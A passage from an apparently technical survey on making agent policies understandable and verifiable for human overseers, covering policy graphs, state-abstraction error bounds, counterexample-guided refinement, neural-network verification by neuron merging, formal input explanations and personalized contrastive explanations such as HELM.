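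The reason it wins is less clear. Neither rival graph had text labels, though Zahavy and colleagues' nodes had pictures. A worker looking for "at the bottom, moving right slowly" among numbered circles has almost no chance, however well the states are grouped, and only one of the 39 workers with Topin and Veloso's graph found the right node. The comparison therefore shows that labels matter a great deal, but it gives little evidence about which way of merging states is best. A fairer test would put the same kind of labels on all three graphs.

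Workers without a graph scored 3%. Random guessing among the three possible actions would score about 33%, so these workers must have shared a wrong idea of how the car moves, probably that it should accelerate toward the flag. Liu and colleagues chose Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive. Their graph was good at correcting one common misconception, but it would presumably help less in a task where people already guess well.

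Each worker also saw only a single graph at a fixed size, so the study supports giving people a well-chosen level with readable labels but doesn't show whether moving up and down the tree helps.

### Grouping by movement, task order and intention

Grouping states by action can be accurate but hard to picture. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) illustrates this with a grid of four rooms connected by doors. Grouping the squares by action gives four groups (up, down, left and right) scattered across all the rooms. The paper instead groups squares that the policy is likely to travel between, which roughly recovers the four rooms. The doors then stand out as intermediate goals, since most routes out of a room go through them. This map of rooms shows where the agent is going, but it no longer predicts the next step from a given square.

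Another option is to drop the states and keep only the order of completed tasks. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) do this for teams of agents that each follow their own policy and see only their own surroundings. Each node in their diagram is a task, marked with the agents who did it. An arrow means one task came before another, and tasks with no path between them could have happened in either order. They prove that a diagram built from one run includes each agent's full sequence of tasks and never contradicts it.

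For a search-and-rescue problem with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagram had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a set of separate graphs adapted from an earlier version of CAPS. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the diagram had 20 nodes and the graphs had 1,274. These comparisons favor the new method because each diagram covers one run, while the larger graphs cover a hundred. All hundred runs of the search-and-rescue problem produced different diagrams, so an overseer would need more than 8 nodes to see what the team might do next time.

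Twenty people answered six questions with each format about who does which task, how likely that is, and in what order. The task-order version gave them a table of assignments, a list of ordering rules and the three most frequent plans. They got an average of 4.25 answers right with it, compared with 3.1 with the separate graphs, in about the same time. However, they rated it higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, so asking overseers which description they prefer would have missed most of the difference. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the familiar flowchart look of the separate graphs.

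A summary can also group behavior by its apparent purpose. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024), a doctoral paper at the AAMAS conference, describes explanations at different levels of detail for an agent in the cooking game Overcooked. The coarse explanation is that the agent intends to deliver soup. An overseer who asks how it will do this gets a plan to move right, then down, then hand over the soup, along with the change each step should produce.

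Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, give the method in full. A person first guesses some desires, each defined by a set of states and an action to take there, such as "holding soup at the service counter, hand it over". The intention to fulfill desire d in state s is then a probability:

I_d(s) = the chance that a run from s reaches one of the desire's states and takes its action there

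I_d(s) is calculated backward along the graph's arrows. An overseer credits the agent with the intention only when I_d(s) reaches a commitment threshold C. Raising C means that a larger share of the stated intentions come true, but more of the agent's behavior goes unexplained.

With C at 0.5, one agent had an identifiable intention 77% of the time and a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, agents that specialized in delivering soup had an identifiable intention only about 15% of the time. Both the frequency of intentions and the chance of fulfilling them are necessary measures, because an agent acting at random also scored well on fulfillment, though it had an identifiable intention less than 0.1% of the time.

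"Intention" in this sense is a forecast, and it doesn't show that the network represents a goal. The method also depends on the observer's guesses, since an agent with a purpose nobody thought of will seem to have none. Still, gaps in even a very coarse timeline of intentions can show where to look more closely. In one run, the agent had no identifiable intention between steps 200 and 280, and the researchers found on closer inspection that it was stuck waiting for its partner to pass a plate.

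### When merging is safe

Whether two states can share a node depends on the overseer's question. If the overseer wants to predict the next action, the states can share a node when the policy takes the same action in both. Jong and Stone proposed a related rule for learning algorithms, which can ignore a feature if states that differ only in that feature share the same optimal action. Such rules are easy to apply because they require only a learned policy and each group can be checked separately. When applied to the robot's own actions, this kind of rule merges the full-battery and low-battery states, which hides the stall.

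To predict total reward, a map must group together only states with the same value under the policy. This separates the ramp states worth 7 and 1.4 points, but it doesn't show how the robot earns or loses those points.

The strictest rule merges two states only if every available action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. The extra strictness matters for foils. When the door is open, the robot takes the door and earns 8 points at either battery level, so the other two rules merge the full-battery and low-battery states. The strictest rule keeps them separate because taking the ramp would earn 7 points with a full battery and 1.4 with a low one, and an overseer who asks "what if it had taken the ramp anyway?" should get the answer for the robot's actual battery level.

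Exact matches are uncommon in large problems, so practical methods merge states that are nearly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove a limit on what this can cost. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States may merge if, for every action, their action values under the best possible policy differ by at most ε. The best policy for the merged problem, when used in the original one, then loses at most

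2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof first bounds how far merging can shift each action value, which is at most ε/(1 − γ) because small errors build up over future steps. The action that looks best after merging can therefore be worse than the true best by at most twice that amount, since its value may be too high and the true best action's value too low. The policy can make this mistake at every step, so summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

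The limit is often too loose to use. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 points in total, and the formula gives 20,000ε, so the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.005. The corresponding limit for merging states with similar rewards and transitions is even looser. With the same γ and only sixteen states, it is informative only if ε is below about three millionths.

Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In the experiments in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a larger ε always meant fewer groups and more lost value, but the amount of value lost for a given reduction in groups varied by task. A related theorem in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) also has error terms that grow as the grouping gets coarser.

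These theorems are about finding a good policy in a simplified problem. An overseer already has a policy and wants to describe it, which allows a simpler guarantee. If the values of all the states in a node under that policy are within ε of each other, the node's average is within ε of each state's value. Most of the methods above don't enforce even this condition, because they work with averages over the recorded states.

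### How rare states disappear

The effect is easy to see in Topin and Veloso's importance formula, which multiplies the difference in value by a factor that shrinks as one kind of state becomes rare. For the robot's battery, with the threshold at 1 point, it works out as follows:

| Locked-door records with a low battery | Importance of the battery | Split? | Stall probability on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
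| 50% | 2.80 | yes | 0% and 20% |
| 10% | 1.68 | yes | 0% and 20% |
| 3% | 0.96 | no | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.56 | no | 0.2% |

Once robots with low batteries make up less than about 3.3% of the records, the map merges them with the rest, and their 20% risk appears as a fraction of a percent.

CAPS's score has a different problem. It compares a group's average value with the average predicted by the arrows and ignores the spread within the group. If the battery is low in one of every ten locked-door runs, the merged store-room node is worth 6.44 points. The robot loses 1 point moving to the merged ramp node, which is worth 7.44, so the two averages agree exactly and the value error is zero. This calculation includes the point lost on the move. The published formula leaves out immediate rewards, and without them the split map scores worse than the merged one. The action entropy is also zero, since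 the robot takes the ramp either way. Splitting by battery would therefore only add to the size penalty, even if the battery were low in half of those runs.

The labels can make things worse. "Battery full" is true in 90% of the merged node's states. With β at 50%, the label would therefore read "door locked and battery full", which is false in exactly the cases where the robot may stall.

Rare states may also be missing from the records. Suppose the door is locked on one run in twenty, and one in ten of those runs starts with a low battery. Five hundred time steps cover about 244 runs. There is a 29% chance that none of these runs has both a locked door and a low battery, and a 78% chance that none includes a stall. This problem affects CAPS's failure figures less because they are based on far more data.

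Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues constructed a case in which a standard score, average action entropy, is better (lower) for the worse of two maps. An agent at a traffic light is rewarded for going up on green and penalized for going up on red, and the light is green only 5% of the time. The agent always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and on red picks at random among the three directions other than up. One map separates green from the other two colors, and the other separates red and merges green with yellow. Only the first preserves the one action that earns a reward, but its entropy is 0.89, against 0.71 for the second, because the agent's harmless random choices on red dominate the average.

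Their Overcooked results seem to include a real example. They described one agent in four vocabularies of increasing detail and built a stand-in agent from each graph. In a kitchen where the two cooks have to pass things over a counter, the original pair averaged about 108 points, while the stand-in's team scored zero with the basic vocabulary. Adding what the partner was holding lowered the action entropy from 1.70 to 1.57, but the team still scored zero. Adding the partner's position instead lowered the entropy only to 1.65 but brought the score back to the original level. Anyone choosing between those two additions by entropy would have picked the one that didn't improve the score.

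Ignoring how often each state occurs is only a partial solution, because it gives very rare states as much weight as common ones. Printing each node's worst recorded value next to its average would be a modest improvement. The robot's merged ramp node would then read "7.44 on average, 2.4 at worst". The second number stays the same however rare low batteries become, as long as the records include at least one low-battery state and the value function is right about it.

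## Abstraction and refinement with proofs

Averaging shrinks a rare stall to a fraction of a percent on a map of the robot's behavior. A map can instead include an arrow between two groups of states whenever even one state in the first can lead to one in the second. Such a map is an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behavior of the original system and possibly some extra ones. The robot's ramp node then has an arrow to "stalled" however rarely the battery is low. The arrow has no probability, so an overseer can't learn from it how often to expect a stall. But if the map has no path to "stalled", the robot provably never stalls.

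The proof is only as good as the list of transitions behind the map, and a short recording may lack the dangerous one.

### The refinement loop

The extra behaviors cause false alarms. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, developed a procedure for removing them in order to check large hardware designs. A program builds a coarse over-approximation and checks whether a property, such as "the robot never stalls", is true of it. If so, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise the program finds a counterexample, a path through the coarse map to a violation, and tries to follow the same path in the original system. If it succeeds, it has found a real fault. If it fails, the counterexample is spurious, so the program splits a group to remove that path and checks again. (A person's question can also decide what to split.)

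Suppose a repaired parcel robot always charges before it leaves the store room. Four states are enough to model it: the store room, the ramp with a full battery, the ramp with a low battery, and stalled. The robot starts in the store room, goes up the ramp with a full battery, delivers and comes back. It might stall if it were on the ramp with a low battery, but it never enters that state.

The coarse map has two nodes, "working" for the first three states and "stalled" for the last. One of the three working states can lead to a stall, so the map has an arrow from "working" to "stalled", and the program raises an alarm. The program then tests the path. A run starts in the store room, and the only next state is the ramp with a full battery, so the alarm is false. The stall can only follow from another working state, which the robot can't reach.

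To remove the path, the program has to separate the store room from the low-battery ramp. The full-battery ramp can go with either. If it joins the store room, the new map has no arrow from that pair to anything else, so the proof is complete with three nodes. If it joins the low-battery ramp, the map still has a path to "stalled", so the program needs a second split, which brings back all four original states.

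Clarke and colleagues' rule would lead to the second choice, because it groups undecided states with the ones responsible for the false arrow. They adopted the rule for speed, having proved that finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Here both splits are equally coarse, and the rule produces the worse one. An unlucky split adds rounds and makes the map longer, but it can't make the answer wrong. The loop has to end, since there can't be more groups than states.

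A proof that a property holds for all paths on the coarse map carries over to the original, because replacing each state in a run with its group gives a path on the map. If the robot could stall, the map would have a path to "stalled", provided that no group mixes stalled and working states. The argument doesn't cover claims that some run exists, such as "the robot can reach the desk". The map can have paths that match no run of the original, so such a claim could be true on the map but false for the robot.

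Merging can also create false loops. In Clarke and colleagues' traffic-light example, green and yellow become a single "go" node with an arrow to itself, so on the map the light might never turn red again.

The largest test was a Fujitsu media processor with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which two other checking programs couldn't handle. The new method abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the result three times, and found a bug that nobody had noticed. For the unrepaired robot, the loop would also end by finding a real fault, in which the door is locked, the battery is low, and the robot takes the ramp and stalls. An overseer can read that counterexample in seconds, however large the map is.

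### Merging neurons

In a neural network, the elements to merge can be the neurons. In the simplest common type of network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Any upper limit on the smaller network's output therefore also holds for the original's.

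One of their examples includes this merge:

8 · max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 4 · max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂)  →  12 · max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each input (4 and −1) and the sum of the two output weights (8 + 4). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the original output is at most 40 and the merged output is at most 48. A proof that the merged output stays below 50 therefore holds for the original too. With a limit of 45, the merged network gives a false alarm at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and the program has to undo the merge.

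Taking the larger weights works only for neurons that raise the final output when their own value rises. Elboher and colleagues therefore replace each neuron with up to four copies, each of which either only raises or only lowers the output as its value rises. They merge only copies of the same kind, and take the smaller weights for those that lower the output. To choose which merge to undo, they run both networks on the false counterexample and look for the neuron where the merge most changed the input weight and value.

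Undoing only some of the merges may be enough to remove a false alarm. In an example in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), one input produces −6 in the original network, 6 after merging, and 1 after some of the merges are undone. With an upper limit of 3 on the output, undoing those merges would remove the false alarm at that input.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 small policy networks of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. They allowed 20 hours per question. On 90 questions about properties that experts had specified, such as whether the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, merging raised the number settled from 35 to 58. On 900 questions about whether small changes in the sensor readings could change the advice, merging lowered the number settled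 from 893 to 805. On the questions that both versions settled, merging reduced the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

The abstract networks that settled the 90 questions averaged 385 neurons, more than the originals' 310, because of the initial copying. They were easier for the computer to check but no shorter for a person to read, and a merged neuron has no name that would help an overseer.

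Later work improved parts of the same loop. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) also deletes neurons, and at each step it undoes the changes that should regain the most accuracy. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) pairs the proof about the small network with a second proof that the small network over-approximates the large one. An auditor can then check both proofs without trusting the program that did the merging.

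### Input features that provably suffice

A proof that an output stays below a limit doesn't explain any particular decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use merged networks to find the parts of an input that settle the network's answer. A set S of input features is a sufficient explanation for input x if

f(x with S fixed and every other feature changed by up to ε) gives the same class as f(x)

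for all such changes, made in any combination. The explanation is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one feature is removed.

In the parcel robot's store room, "door locked" is a sufficient explanation for taking the ramp, because no change to the battery reading alters the choice. This proves the defect to an overseer who knows that the battery should matter.

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time, each time trying to prove that the rest still suffice. Each proof is slow on a large network, so Bassan and colleagues run it on a smaller, abstract network. For each class, this network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score in the chosen class's range is above the highest score in every other range, the original network must choose the same class.

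They illustrate this with a toy network that has three inputs and chooses class 2. (The toy uses a simplified merging rule that isn't valid in general, unlike the one in their experiments.)

| Features fixed | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proved sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
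| 3 only | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 only | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

In the third row the ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether feature 3 is enough. The algorithm then looks for an input that seems to change the class and runs it through the original network. If the class changes there too, the dropped feature has to stay in the explanation. If not, the algorithm refines the abstract network and tries again. In the experiments it begins with a tenth of the original network's neurons and adds another tenth at each refinement.

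The researchers compared this, on three sets of images, with running every proof on the full network. The explanation sizes below are averages from runs stopped after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively, and the times are averages per image.

| Images | Pixels | Size, full network | Size, with refinement | Time, full network | Time, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
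| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Given unlimited time, both methods arrive at the same explanation, so the smaller sizes reflect a gain in speed. No single level of abstraction did as well as moving from coarse to fine, which reduced explanations for the digits to 204 pixels. When time ran out, an abstract network with 10% of the neurons left explanations of 507 pixels, one with 50% left 285, and one with 90% left 373. The coarsest network was fast but could rule out few pixels, while the finest could rule out more but was slow.

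Bassan and colleagues suggest that users could look at the explanations from successive levels and stop when one is good enough. Refining the abstract network makes the explanation shorter, whereas refining a state map makes the map longer. An overseer who stops early has a correct explanation that includes pixels that don't matter, so there is little reason to show her the coarse version if the fine one is ready.

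The size of an explanation also depends heavily on ε, the amount by which the other pixels may change. In a separate test on the digits, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, even a change of 0.012 is barely visible. A short explanation may therefore mean that the guarantee is weak, so an overseer needs to see ε next to it.

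Anchors, a widely used method that tests random changes to the input instead of proving its explanations, took about a second per image or less. But the pixels it presented as sufficient to determine the answer were truly sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the everyday objects.

### Successors in 2026

Dropping features one at a time is slow, but it isn't safe to test each feature separately and then drop all those that seem irrelevant. Suppose a robot stops if either of two sensors detects a person, and both currently do. Changing either reading alone makes no difference, but changing both sets the robot moving.

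*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating the most that each feature could contribute toward a different answer. If the contributions of a batch add up to less than the network's margin, the method can drop the whole batch in one step. It then runs VERIX+, the leading earlier method, to remove any unneeded features that the quick calculation couldn't rule out. On four image networks, the combination was always faster than VERIX+ alone and gave smaller explanations on three. For one digit-recognition network, it cut the explanation from 160 features to 114 and the time from 57 seconds to 34. Without the VERIX+ step, it took under 6 seconds and gave 122 features, which is probably the better trade-off for most purposes. The method also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network.

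In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use logical formulas as explanations because fixing individual features can't express relations between them, such as one pixel being brighter than another. Each formula guarantees the same class for every input that satisfies it. To make deep networks manageable, they restrict some internal neurons to the on or off state they have for the input being explained. The formula then covers fewer inputs but stays correct. By their own account, the results remain "large and complex", and people need a separate visualization tool to interpret them.

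### Proofs about policies and agent programs

A proof about one decision, or about a network's output at one moment, doesn't establish where a policy leads over many steps. In *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies*, Saribatur and Eiter (2018) consider whether a robot searching an unfamiliar grid for a missing person always succeeds, wherever the obstacles are. Even a 5-by-5 grid has more than 33 million possible states, so they drop some facts and merge some cells. When a rule depends on a dropped fact, they make its conclusion optional. For example, if the state of the door were dropped from the parcel robot's rules, "take the ramp if the door is locked" would become "may take the ramp". The simplified version keeps every original behavior but adds some spurious ones. A failure found on the merged grid can show which few details matter.

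The search policy was a set of handwritten rules. To use the same method on a neural network, someone would first have to convert the network into rules, as Bastani and colleagues did by extracting decision trees. The proof would then apply to the rules, and to the network only where the two agree.

An over-approximation supports claims about what an agent never does. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) defines a closer match, which also supports claims about what the agent can achieve. It starts with a detailed description of an agent, a high-level one, and a mapping between them. In the paper's example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level action "deliver" maps to a short program, "unload, then get a signature", and the fact "priority shipment" maps to "the weather is bad or the shipment is express".

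Two situations match if they agree on every high-level fact and if any high-level action that is possible in one can be carried out in the other, leading to situations that match again. The high-level description is a sound abstraction if every world that fits the detailed description has a matching world that fits the high-level one. It is complete if the same is true in the other direction. If the abstraction is sound, any plan that is certain to work according to the high-level description can be carried out in some detailed way that must work too. If it is complete, anything that is possible according to the high-level description is also possible according to the detailed one.

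The café example shows the difference between soundness and completeness. The high-level description doesn't specify whether the shipment has priority, and priority shipments aren't allowed to use route B. The detailed description lists the shipment as express, so it can't use route B. The high-level description is incomplete because it leaves route B open, but this doesn't make it unsound, since it never guarantees that the route is available.

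A soundness proof must show that the high-level starting facts, once translated, are true in the detailed description, and that the stated conditions and effects of each high-level action match those of its program after any sequence of earlier actions. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) reduces the remaining test for completeness to comparing starting facts. The high-level facts must be exactly what is left of the detailed ones after removing everything that only the detailed vocabulary can express. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends the definitions to actions with several possible outcomes, such as crossing the ramp with a low battery.

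Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions under which every sequence of detailed actions corresponds to exactly one sequence of high-level actions. This is the most useful result for an overseer because it lets a program monitor detailed actions and report them at a high level. For example, the program can turn a log of roads, an unloading and a signature into "took route A, then route C, delivered" for a client or manager. A log without the signature doesn't count as a delivery. The developers who read a coding agent's plan as a record of its work had no guarantee that the plan matched the agent's actions.

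Somebody still has to write the high-level description. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave the task to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. It was almost error-free when it only had to leave out a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more mistakes when it had to combine alternative actions, or a sequence such as entering a username and a password, into a single action. The researchers checked the results with planning software and human experts but didn't attempt a proof of soundness. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but an automatic proof check would matter more than the model's error rate, because it would catch a faulty description whoever wrote it.

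These definitions compare two descriptions of an agent's actions. Causal abstraction, a related idea, compares a high-level description with a network's internal computation.

### Network size, formal properties and readability

All the networks in these experiments are small. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons each, and Bassan and colleagues' digit network has 1,400. Their network for everyday objects has just over four million weights, while a language-model agent may have many billions. Exact verification is NP-complete, so the worst-case time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Merging doesn't always help much. On a small text classifier for medical safety, it cut the average time only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds and left the explanations the same size. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having few nonlinear neurons, and expect larger gains on bigger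 models.

A faster verifier would still need a formal property to check. "The robot never stalls" is easy to state formally, but an overseer who wants to know whether a coding agent did what its user meant has no formula to verify. Even a precise property may cover less than it seems to. The ACAS Xu proofs concern the advice that a network gives for certain sensor readings. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move afterward, so proving that they won't would also require a model of flight.

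Readability is the least studied problem. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that, because the verifier guarantees fidelity, size is the only measure left for comparing formal explanations, and that smaller is strictly better. But a reader may find 114 scattered pixels harder to interpret than 160 that trace the outline of a digit. Bassan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about readability. In their traffic-sign explanations, 93% of the pixels lay within the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. However, they didn't test whether people could predict the network's behavior better with the explanations than without them. For a network that guides a taxiing aircraft from camera images, their method took 36 seconds instead of the 8,815 reported by earlier researchers, but the average explanation still contained 699 pixels.

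An overseer can sometimes use a proof without reading it. To approve the repaired robot, she needs only the property, the assumptions behind the model, and a checker she trusts, regardless of how many nodes the final map had.

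## Adding detail until the overseer's question is answered

In hardware verification, a false counterexample determines which detail the program restores. An overseer's objection can likewise determine which detail an explanation adds. Someone who asks why a robot didn't drive straight to its destination has described a plan that she believes would work. If it wouldn't, she doesn't know some fact about the task or hasn't taken it into account. *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) builds on this idea with a procedure known as HELM, which looks for the facts that make her plan fail and take the least effort to explain. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) extends the procedure and tests one of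 its assumptions on people.

### A lattice of possible understandings

HELM starts from a planning model, which lists the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the agent can take it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). To coarsen the model, a program deletes some facts wherever they appear. If it deletes the battery level, no action requires a charged battery any more.

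The deletion only removes requirements, so the coarse model is an over-approximation in which every working plan still works and some failing plans now work too. It also plausibly matches a newcomer's understanding, since someone who doesn't know about the battery requirement will think the robot can do more than it can.

These models form a lattice. The full model is at the bottom, and each step upward deletes one more fact. If there are five facts that a person might not know, a complete lattice contains 2⁵ = 32 models. HELM assumes that the overseer's understanding matches one of these models, but it does not require anyone to know which one.

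The overseer wouldn't have proposed the foil unless it worked in her model, so HELM can rule out every model in which it fails. Several models usually remain. HELM takes the coarsest, without guessing which one is hers, and searches for facts that make the foil fail in it. Those facts also make it fail in the more detailed models, because extra facts can only add requirements.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that this caution doesn't make the answers too long, even though the coarsest model treats the overseer as knowing almost nothing. A fact she already knows can't be what makes her foil fail, because the foil would then have failed in her own model too. The minimal answer for someone who knows nothing is therefore also minimal for her. This assumes that she has thought through the consequences of what she knows. If she hasn't, HELM may repeat a fact she had overlooked, which is probably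 what she needs.

### Two questions about a Mars rover

A rover has to collect a rock sample from a nearby site. It plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to the site and take the sample. Its overseer may be unaware of up to five facts: whether the battery is above 25%, above 50% and above 75%, whether the storage compartment is full, and whether the solar panels are active.

A newcomer asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the site and take the sample. Sampling requires a battery above 75%, and the rover's is currently lower. Her proposed plan, the foil, fails in all 16 models that include whether the battery is above 75%, so her own model must be one that leaves this out. HELM then adds this fact to the coarsest model, which means telling her about the requirement, that the battery doesn't currently meet it, and that recharging at the lander would fix this. With the fact added,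 her plan no longer works, and she can see why the rover takes a detour. The message also mentions other actions with the same requirement, such as soil sampling, but leaves out the storage compartment and the solar panels.

An engineer who knows about the battery asks instead why the rover doesn't drive to the site, charge from its solar cells there, and then take the sample. Telling her about the 75% requirement wouldn't help, because her plan already provides for it. She needs to know that solar charging requires active panels and that the rover's panels aren't active.

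| Fact added to the coarsest model | Newcomer's plan | Engineer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling needs a battery above 75% | fails | still works |
| Solar charging needs active panels | still works | fails |
| Whether the storage compartment is full | still works | still works |

The two overseers get different answers about the same plan, although the system never asked either of them about her background.

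### Finding the cheapest answer

With a single foil, the search is easy. A plan in these models fails as soon as one step has an unmet requirement, so the program can test each fact separately and choose the one that works with the smallest change to the overseer's model. HELM measures the size of that change by counting the edits a fact would make to the model, so a fact that appears in many actions counts as a larger change than one that appears in a single action.

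The problem becomes harder when the overseer has several alternatives, or foils, in mind, because one fact may defeat two or three of them. Choosing the fewest facts that together defeat every foil amounts to the set-cover problem, in which one must cover every item in a collection of overlapping groups using as few of the groups as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues show how to rewrite any set-cover problem as a set of foils and facts, so their problem is at least as hard. A program can also quickly check whether a proposed set of facts defeats every foil, so the problem is NP-complete, like exact verification of neural networks.

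HELM's faster alternative is a greedy method that repeatedly adds the fact with the lowest cost per foil defeated. Suppose there are six foils and three equally costly facts. Fact A defeats foils 1 to 3, fact B defeats 4 to 6, and fact C defeats 2 to 5. The greedy method starts with C, which defeats the most foils, and then needs A for foil 1 and B for foil 6. It uses three facts when A and B would have been enough.

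A guarantee limits how wasteful this can get. If no single fact defeats more than k foils, the greedy answer costs at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

times as much as the cheapest one. This sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of k, so it rises slowly, from about 2.1 when k is 4 to 5.2 when k is 100. (Both HELM papers give the factor as ln k, which can't be right for small k, since it is zero when k is 1.)

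Actual losses were much smaller. On five standard planning domains with four foils each, greedy explanations were 1.4% to 7.3% larger than the smallest ones and took 40% to 76% less time to find. With one foil, the greedy method was sometimes slower than an exhaustive search. Answering only the question asked mattered more, because it kept explanations short. In the rover problems with four foils, the smallest explanation made about 11 changes to the overseer's model, while explaining all twelve candidate kinds of fact would have made 193. However, a program generated these foils, and people's questions may be vaguer.

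The 2021 version also covers foils that would work but cost more than the agent's plan. For these foils, HELM adds facts until the foil's cost in the overseer's model exceeds the plan's. In one block-stacking task, the missing fact was that some blocks were unsteady, which raised the cost of stacking anything on them. With costlier foils, facts can matter in combination, so the greedy guarantee no longer applies.

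Designers can also decide which facts come first. A robot that puts away groceries could explain that medicines belong in the medicine cabinet before it mentions how its arm can grip a bottle.

Finally, an overseer may be mistaken as well as uninformed. HELM then assumes she may be wrong about any fact, and for each fact in its answer it includes everything the full model contains about that fact. The foil fails regardless of what she believes about the other facts. However, the answer is longer, and she may already know much of it.

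### The Sokoban study

HELM assumes that people find a coarse model easier to work with than a full one. To test this, Sreedharan and colleagues asked 28 students to play a variant of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. The variant also required the player to turn on a switch first. The students had five minutes to finish, and they knew which actions existed but not what each action did or required.

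Whenever a student tried an impossible action, the program explained why it failed. Fourteen students saw the full state of the game, every requirement of the failed action and the entire model of the task. The other fourteen saw only the parts that involved one of the unmet requirements. Each time they failed again, the program kept the earlier facts and added another.

Students with the abstract explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for those with the full explanations. Their weighted workload on a standard questionnaire was 8.4, compared with 10.1. Most of that difference came from mental demand, which scored 1.4 with the abstract explanations and 2.9 with the full ones. Physical demand and performance, two of the questionnaire's six parts, scored better with the full explanations.

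These results are in the direction expected from HELM, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives only averages for two small groups, with no measure of spread or significance test, so a gap of 37 seconds could be due to a few slow players. The program also picked the unmet requirement at random instead of using HELM's search. And unlike an overseer, who is trying to understand someone else's policy, the students were trying to understand their own failed moves.

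The study offers some support for starting with little detail and adding facts after each failure. But no student chose the level of detail, so the study can't show whether people would ask for the right facts if given the choice.

### Simplifying the reasoning

A person can know every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what follows. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) generalizes HELM to deal with this. In its example, a robot chef says it can't bake a cake. The robot's planner reached that conclusion by considering arm movements, possible slips and long sequences of steps, which no user would want to read. A simpler explanation is that the robot has no whisk, so it can't mix the batter a cake needs. This explanation holds even in an imaginary kitchen where the arm can reach everything and nothing slips.

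The framework first turns the user's question into an explanatory criterion, a limit that no policy can beat. The criterion may be that every policy costs at least a certain amount, that no policy can reach the goal at all, or that no policy can reach it with more than a certain probability. The chef's answer uses the second criterion, that no policy can reach the goal.

Next, the framework simplifies the model. A simplification T is sound for a criterion κ and a model M if

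κ holds in T(M) ⇒ κ holds in M

Anything impossible in the simple model must also be impossible in the original. The paper guarantees this by using only optimistic simplifications, which can make the goal easier to reach but never harder.

The method simplifies the problem in four ways. State abstraction deletes facts, as in HELM. If mixing produces smooth batter half the time, bubbly batter a quarter of the time and no batter otherwise, ignoring the bubbles leaves a 75% chance of batter. Determinization turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action, so the robot can choose the outcome. Decomposition replaces the goal with an intermediate goal that every successful plan must reach, such as having batter. Local approximation removes irrelevant parts of the problem, such as an industrial mixer that a home robot could never use.

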